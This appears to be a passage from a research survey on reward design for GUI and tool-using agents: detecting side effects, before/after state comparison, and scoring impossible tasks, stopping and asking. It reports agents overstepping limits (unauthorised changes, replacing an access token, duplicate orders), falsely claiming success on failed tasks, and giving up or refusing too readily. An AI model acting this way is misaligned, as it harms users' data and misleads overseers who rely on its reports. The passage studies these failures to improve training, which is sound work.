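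An agent's success rate is a poor guide to how often it makes unauthorised changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal about equally often (87.6% and 88.1%), but DeepSeek made such changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found that such changes were rare on its own, simpler tasks, but acknowledges that its checks would pass an agent that created a duplicate record. In one task, the agent only had to read an access token for a news feed, but three of the four models tried to replace the token, which would normally stop the old one from working.

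### How well judges notice side effects

The experts who labelled the attempts in *AgentRewardBench* also marked side effects, meaning unnecessary actions by the agent that could have unintended consequences, and the judges did the same. The published recall figures imply that the experts found side effects in 72 of the 1,106 test attempts (6.5%). The last column below is calculated from that number.

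| Judge and what it received of the final page | Precision | Recall | Share of all attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, neither form | 7.2% | 76.4% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini, text outline | 7.2% | 70.8% | 64% |
| GPT-4o mini, screenshot | 6.6% | 31.9% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini, both | 6.5% | 31.9% | 32% |
| GPT-4o, text outline | 7.7% | 91.7% | 77% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 14.1% | 44.4% | 21% |

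A judge that flagged attempts at random would have a precision of 6.5%, and its recall would equal the share it flagged. GPT-4o mini with a screenshot did no better than chance, and changing the model's input mostly changed how often it flagged attempts. GPT-4o found nearly all the side effects, but it flagged more than three-quarters of the attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than chance, but about six in seven of the attempts it flagged had no side effects.

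Part of the problem may be that the question is about actions that *could* cause harm, which leaves a lot to the reader's judgment. The benchmark measured agreement between the experts only for success, so the side-effect labels may be unreliable too.

These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and few figures exist for newer ones. Newer judges may flag too few side effects rather than too many, since those that Sun and colleagues tested tended to give successful attempts the best side-effect rating. However, the two studies used different questions and scales.

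### A separate pass over the attempt

A judge's rubric also can't easily cover every kind of damage. The Universal Verifier writes its rubric before it reads the attempt. For an agent buying face wash, the rubric can include a check for the wrong product, but not for every extra item, subscription, changed address or unwanted message. Rosset and colleagues note that rubrics are not designed to list all the ways a task can go wrong. A rubric that did would also contain many criteria irrelevant to most attempts.

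After scoring the rubric, the verifier therefore checks the attempt again for actions with material consequences that the user did not request and that no criterion has already penalised. It adds any it finds to the rubric. If an agent had earned 8 of 8 points and the verifier added a 4-point criterion for an unwanted subscription, the process score would fall to 8/12, or 0.67. A minor side effect would lower the score less. The outcome, however, almost always changes to a failure.

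Rosset and colleagues' benchmark has human labels only for process and outcome, so it cannot be used to measure how many side effects this pass finds or how many it wrongly reports. The pass can also find only side effects that appear in the recording. It could catch the deleted photos if the agent deleted them in a file manager, but not a setting that a program changed without showing the change on screen.

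### Comparing the machine before and after

A script can look for damage without anyone having to predict it. It records the state before the attempt, records it again afterwards, and lists every difference. Call the changes that the agent made *D*, the changes that the task requires *R*, and other changes that are acceptable *P*. An ordinary checker tests only whether the required changes are there:

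R ⊆ D

*Δτ-Bench* (2026) defines success in this way, so additional changes cost the agent nothing. A check for side effects also requires every change to be on one of the two lists:

R ⊆ D ⊆ R ∪ P

For the export task, *R* contains the new PDF. *P* might contain the word processor's list of recent files and its record of the last folder used. The missing photos are in neither, so the attempt fails even though nobody wrote a rule about photos.

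AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark, is an early example of checking for such damage. According to *ProST* (2025), it has 750 tasks in simulated versions of nine everyday apps, including Amazon, Gmail and Venmo, and scores them with hand-written tests of the final database. *Task Success Is Not Enough* notes that AppWorld also checks for unexpected modifications. Its agents write code that calls the apps' programming interfaces instead of operating a screen.

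*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) applies the strict rule to copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, where agents also work through code. The system copies every database table before and after the attempt and sorts the differences into added, deleted and modified records. The agent fails the task unless every difference matches something the task expects or affects only a field on an explicit ignore list. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) instead compares the final database with a complete correct version, which exposes duplicate records and changes to unrelated ones.

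The method also works for GUI agents if the script can reach the data. *LegacyWorld* (2026) tests agents on old Windows programs, including one for dental records. It compares the patient database before and after the agent runs, and accepts only the intended changes to rows or fields. It detects damage only in the files, records and settings that it monitors.

### Changes that happen anyway

A desktop has many more incidental changes than a small database. Opening a browser alone can change caches, logs and cookies. If the script treats all these changes as damage, it will fail correct work, but if its list of permitted changes is too broad, it will miss real damage. *Agent-Diff* ignores fields such as the time of the last update. A developer of desktop tasks could identify many of the harmless changes by recording what changes on an idle machine and during several solutions known to cause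 no damage.

Other checks deliberately ignore the rest of the file. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) generate a spreadsheet task in which the agent has to put a formula in cell D5. To test the checker, they alter cells A1 and F10 and require the score to stay at 1. This prevents the checker from rejecting good work over irrelevant details, but an agent that gets D5 right also receives full marks if it overwrites the user's data in A1. Comparing the other cells separately would catch this without making the test for D5 stricter.

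People don't always agree on what belongs on the list. Three annotators reviewed a sample of the changes in *Task Success Is Not Enough*. They reached a clear majority on 78 changes and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those, but they reached no clear majority on some others.

The comparison also needs testing. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) tested it by damaging each type of database before the experiment and confirming that the script detected the damage.

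### Messages sent and damage undone

Some actions have effects outside the machine. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, half of the runs with unauthorised changes had an effect that outsiders could see, such as an email to a customer. A script can read a remote service again afterwards, as *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) does for GitHub issues, but the paper points out that this neither reverses a change nor proves who made it. Training on simulated services avoids most of the difficulty, because a sent message is then a record that the script can compare.

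A before-and-after comparison also misses damage that the agent repairs. If the agent deletes the photos and later restores them, the two states match. Kang and colleagues therefore check for planted hazards after every step and count the whole attempt as unsafe if they find a single violation. The main measure in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, by contrast, counts only losses that remain after an attempt at recovery. The paper records the initial damage and failed destructive commands separately.

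Neither rule suits every case. An agent that deletes a file and then restores it may leave the user no worse off, but deleting a sent message changes little once the recipient has read it. Checking each step is also harder for GUI agents than for agents that use tool calls. A tool call names the record it changes, but a click gives only a screen position, so the script has to inspect the machine to find out what the click did.

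### Putting the damage into the reward

Kang and colleagues define a reward that multiplies the score for the task by a safety score:

r = r_task × r_safe

The safety score is 1 if the agent never triggered a hazard and 0 otherwise. Another option is to subtract a penalty for damage. The table shows both for the eight export attempts, with a penalty of 1.5.

| Attempts | Advantage, end result only | Advantage, damage sets reward to 0 | Advantage, damage costs 1.5 |
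|---|---|---|---|
| Four delete the photos and succeed | +0.77 | −0.38 | −0.77 |
| One finds the export option and succeeds | +0.77 | +2.65 | +2.32 |
| Three do no damage but fail | −1.29 | −0.38 | +0.26 |

Both versions favour the clean success. Like a hard gate, multiplication treats losing the photos as no worse than failing harmlessly. Subtraction distinguishes the two, but it can teach the agent to do nothing. An agent that succeeds with probability *p* and is flagged for damage with probability *f* earns p − λf on average, where λ is the size of the penalty. Stopping at once earns 0 if the detector never flags it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 21% of attempts. At that rate, with a penalty of 1, trying would earn less than stopping on any task the agent completed less than 21% of the time. Most of those flags would be false, so this kind of penalty needs a far more precise detector.

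There is little evidence from training GUI agents with rewards that account for such damage. The gate in *Learning What to Change* covers damage to protected data, but its agents use tools rather than a screen. Kang and colleagues trained a GUI agent, but they used their combined criterion only to select recordings for supervised training. Their reinforcement learning rewarded only task completion.

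They measured safety with OS-BLIND, a 2026 benchmark in which ordinary requests lead to harm in risky circumstances. Its score is how often an agent avoids completing the harm, so an agent that fails by accident scores as well as one that notices the danger. Supervised training on ordinary tasks alone gave an avoidance rate of 6.7%. Adding recordings of safe behaviour and refusals raised it to 66.3%, mostly because of just 81 refusals. Reinforcement learning then raised success on OSWorld from 49.7% to 54.2%, while avoidance fell to 64.3%. The decline is small, but nothing in the reward would have discouraged a larger one.

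## Rewarding an agent for stopping or asking when a task cannot be done

Some instructions are impossible to carry out, for example because the program no longer has the feature the user wants or never had it. The agent should then say so and stop, ideally before changing anything. Such a task has no finished state for a checker to detect, so the reward needs a different rule.

### How OSWorld scores an impossible task

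Xie and colleagues included 30 infeasible tasks among OSWorld's 369, or 8.1%. These tasks involve features that developers have since removed or that real users wrongly believed to exist. The checker for these tasks scores the agent's output instead of the machine's state. The agent earns 1 if it outputs FAIL to declare the task infeasible, and 0 if it doesn't. On a feasible task, FAIL always earns 0.

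The agent's prompt has to explain that the agent can declare a task impossible. The prompt in *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tells Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write "[INFEASIBLE]" if a fundamental barrier makes the task impossible. Writing this triggers the FAIL action.

Whether a task is infeasible can depend on a few words in its instruction. XLANG Lab points out that an agent can download an image but can't do so in the image editor GIMP, and some instructions didn't make clear whether the agent had to use GIMP. Other tasks counted as infeasible because their writers had one program in mind, although an agent could complete them by combining several. The lab added restrictions to some instructions, such as "using only built-in features", to rule out unintended solutions.

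### When giving up pays as well as trying

Suppose a share *f* of the tasks is infeasible and an agent succeeds on a share *s* of the rest. If it always tries and never declares failure, it earns (1 − f)s on average. If it always outputs FAIL, it earns *f*. The two are equal when

s = f / (1 − f)

An agent that outputs FAIL on every OSWorld task would have a success rate of 8.8%, because FAIL is the correct response to the benchmark's 30 infeasible tasks. In 2024, the best agent working from screenshots alone scored lower, at 5.8% on the whole benchmark.

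Current agents are far above that level, but the same calculation applies to each task. If an agent thinks a task is infeasible with probability *q*, its expected reward is *q* for answering FAIL and (1 − q)s for trying, where *s* is now its chance of success if the task is feasible. Giving up therefore has the higher expected reward when q > s/(1 + s).

| Chance of success if the task is feasible | Giving up pays if the chance that it is infeasible exceeds |
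|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 47% |

Even a strong agent gains by giving up on a task that is probably feasible if it has little chance of completing it. Giving up earns more than trying when the probability that the task is infeasible exceeds (s + c)/(1 + s + c), where *s* is the agent's chance of success if the task is feasible and *c* is the penalty for wrongly declaring it infeasible. With a 10% chance of success, a penalty of 0.5 raises this threshold from 9% to 38%. But an agent stuck on a feasible task then earns −0.5 for admitting that it is stuck and 0 for falsely claiming success.

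GRPO adds another difficulty because it compares only attempts at the same task. If none of eight attempts completes a feasible task, FAIL earns the same 0 as the other attempts, so GRPO doesn't discourage it. On an infeasible task, a lone FAIL among eight attempts gets an advantage of +2.65. Training on a mixture of infeasible and very hard tasks could therefore teach an agent to give up whenever a task looks difficult.

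Benchmarks outside GUI work can also reward an agent for doing nothing. τ-bench tests customer-service agents that use tools, and it compares the final database with the expected one. If the company's rules forbid what a customer wants, the database should stay unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that does nothing can pass such tasks. OSWorld at least requires the agent to declare that the task cannot be done, so an idle agent gets no reward.

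### Agents that give up too easily, and agents that never do

Xie and colleagues found that some early agents overused FAIL. Gemini Pro, working from screenshots alone, often output FAIL and refused to continue, which earned it undeserved points on infeasible tasks. GPT-4V did slightly better on infeasible tasks (16.7%, or only five of 30) than on feasible ones (13.3%).

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite problem in a much stronger system. One part checks whether the task is feasible, another writes a plan, and an executor operates the screen. The system failed 71 of 361 OSWorld tasks. The executor claimed success in 64 of these, ran out of steps in six, and was stopped by a content filter in one. It never output FAIL in about 9,100 calls. In one failed attempt, it wrote "I should declare the task as infeasible" and then reported that the task was done.

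The scoring gave the executor little reason to report failure. The feasibility check had already rejected 20 of the 27 infeasible tasks, without rejecting any feasible ones. The other seven must be among the 71 failures, since only FAIL earns points on infeasible tasks. The other 64 failures were on feasible tasks, where FAIL would have scored 0, the same as a false claim of success. The executor may also have relied on the earlier check. But a weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, also made false claims, and only 44.9% of its claims of success were correct.

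Training data may be another cause. *CUA-Gym* and *UI-Mate* accept a training task only if its check gives full marks to a finished state. This rules out infeasible tasks, so an agent trained only on the accepted tasks never earns a reward for stopping when a task cannot be done.

Developers could create infeasible tasks by removing something that a feasible task needs. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) does this for agents that use software tools, by removing tools that earlier solutions relied on. People reviewed 283 of these tasks and confirmed that 268 (94.7%) were impossible. Most of the other 15 were still possible because another tool did the same job or because the request contained the missing information. A desktop usually offers more ways to complete a task than a short list of tools does, so this method would probably mislabel a larger share of GUI tasks.

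Checking feasibility before the agent starts needs no training. Kumar and colleagues' check reads files, inspects windows, runs harmless shell commands and searches the web. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), by Huawei's openJiuwen Team, uses a similar read-only check, which can end a task as infeasible only if it has found evidence. Stopping then leaves the machine unchanged. An early check can miss obstacles that appear later, such as a required login at checkout.

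### Impossible, or abandoned too early?

A programmatic checker uses a label, written in advance, that marks the task as infeasible. A model judge has to infer from the recording whether the task was impossible or the agent gave up too soon. One success is enough to prove a task possible, but proving it impossible means ruling out routes the agent never tried, which the recording doesn't show.

Rosset and colleagues give their Universal Verifier rules for judging an agent when a task cannot be done. If an agent reports that a business has no online booking, the verifier accepts the report when none of the pages shows any sign of booking and it is not common knowledge that the business offers it. The verifier rejects the report if a screenshot shows a booking calendar. It also penalises agents that don't search far enough, such as one that named the top hockey team in a conference after checking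 only one of its two divisions.

The verifier also distinguishes failures the agent could have avoided from those it couldn't. Only the avoidable ones cost points in the process score.

| Outside the agent's control | Avoidable |
|---|---|
| A CAPTCHA, or a login wall when the agent has no password | Choosing the wrong product or place |
| A discontinued product or a closed business | Claiming success without evidence |
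| Nothing available on the requested date | Giving up after one failed attempt |
| No search result that meets every condition | Ignoring available filters or skipping required steps |

An agent that clearly reports an obstacle outside its control keeps full marks for process, but the outcome still counts as a failure. If the agent finds another source and delivers a correct result, it succeeds on both process and outcome.

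Whether training uses the outcome score or the process score affects whether an agent learns to report that a task is blocked. Suppose a login wall blocks all eight attempts at a task, and four report it while four invent a result. The outcome score is 0 for all eight, which provides GRPO with no training signal. If the verifier wrongly accepts one of the invented results, training reinforces the invention. If the process score gives the honest attempts 1 and the others 0.5, the honest ones get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The drawback of the process score is that people agree less about how well an agent worked than about whether it succeeded, and whether it gave up too early is partly a matter of opinion.

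### Why SeekJudge drops its infeasibility score

SeekJudge scores each attempt from 0 to 100 for how likely it is that the goal was impossible whatever the agent did. Wan and colleagues instruct it not to raise this score because of the agent's mistakes. If one of several parts of a task involves something that doesn't exist, the score should rise only in proportion to that part.

SeekJudge's verdicts on recorded attempts depend partly on a score for whether the task can be done. Wan and colleagues remove this score for reinforcement learning, along with a score for how ambiguous the instruction is. All the attempts in a GRPO group have the same goal, so the feasibility score would add the same amount to every reward, and GRPO would cancel it by subtracting the group's average.

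Although the score can't rank the attempts by itself, a reward for stopping could use it to decide which ending deserves credit:

r = D if the task is infeasible, and S if it is feasible

Here D is 1 if the agent declared the task impossible and 0 otherwise, and S is the judge's score for completing it. When a task is impossible, training would then favour attempts in which the agent says so over those in which it claims success. OSWorld's checkers work the same way, using a label written in advance that marks whether the task is possible. A judge would have to estimate this label, preferably once for the whole group, because attempts at the same task could otherwise be scored by different rules.

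### Training an agent to stop when it has finished

Agents also need to stop once a task is done. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained Holo3, a 35-billion-parameter GUI agent, on copies of real websites. On the copy of Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, the agent had to order a logo and stop. Sometimes it placed the order correctly but then kept going and placed a second order.

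The completion verifier, Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives the task and the current screenshot and returns whether the task is complete, the evidence, and the best next action. In training, a step earns 1 for making progress and 0 for continuing after the task is complete. GRPO uses these rewards, while a second part of the training teaches the agent to imitate the verifier's recommended action, mainly where the agent's own action scored badly.

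Sahu and Pandey tested each part alone on 34 screens from new attempts, all showing moments when the agent should stop.

| Training | Share of screens on which the agent stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Rewards only | 0% |
| Imitation only | 100% |
| Both | 97% |

GRPO can reinforce only actions that the agent tries, and the untrained agent did not stop on any of the 15 screens examined. For the same reason, an executor that never outputs FAIL, like the one in *CURA*, would probably need examples of correct FAIL outputs before rewards could help.

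These percentages don't show whether the agent stops at the right time, because an agent that stopped on every screen would also score 100%. After training on only eight examples, the agent did stop on some unfinished tasks. To prevent this, Sahu and Pandey accept a stop only if the verifier confirms that the task is complete. In a small test, the verifier passed both finished tasks and none of the 14 unfinished ones.

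The same verifier chose the test screens and defined the right answer on them. The researchers also read the website's database after full attempts, to get evidence independent of the verifier. The trained and untrained agents each completed the Fiverr task in two of five attempts. The untrained agent never carried on after finishing in these attempts, so the training had no such error to correct.

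Of the four corrections Sahu and Pandey tried to teach, stopping was the most reliable. Its success rate had a standard deviation of 6 points over five training runs. For clicking a search filter, the standard deviation was 35 points, and runs ranged from 0% to 86%. Sahu and Pandey withdrew an earlier draft's claim, based on failed runs, that training couldn't teach this click. Even the result for stopping depended on the training data. With three new batches of data and eight runs on each, the average success rate was 79% instead of 97%.

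Sahu and Pandey estimate that if results vary as much as they did for the click, a single run would make a real gain of 7.7 points look like a loss at least a third of the time. This is a good reason to repeat training runs, but the estimate is based on how much one action varied on selected screens. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, success on whole tasks varied by only about two points between repeated runs.

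### Asking the user

Some tasks are possible but lack information that only the user has, such as which of two matching emails to forward. The Universal Verifier scores both process and outcome as successes when the agent asks for that information. If the agent guesses instead and the result isn't what the user wanted, the outcome is a failure.

It treats permission similarly. An agent that stops before a purchase because it has no permission to buy succeeds on both scores, while one that stops despite having permission fails on both.

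Full credit for asking could lead an agent to end every attempt with a question, just as a reward for FAIL can lead it to give up. A simulated user, like the one in some of MobileWorld's phone tasks, can answer the question and let the attempt continue. The reward can then depend on the finished task, with a small penalty for each question.

Suppose an agent guesses the user's meaning correctly with probability *p*, completes the task with probability *s* once it has the right meaning, and pays *c* for a question. Guessing earns ps on average and asking earns s − c, so asking pays when

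p < 1 − c/s

If completing the task earns a reward of 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing it when it understands the request, and the penalty for asking is 0.1, the agent should ask when it is less than 87.5% sure what the user means. With no penalty, it gains by asking whenever it has any doubt. If the penalty is larger than the agent's chance of completing the task, asking lowers its expected reward even when it has no idea what the user means.
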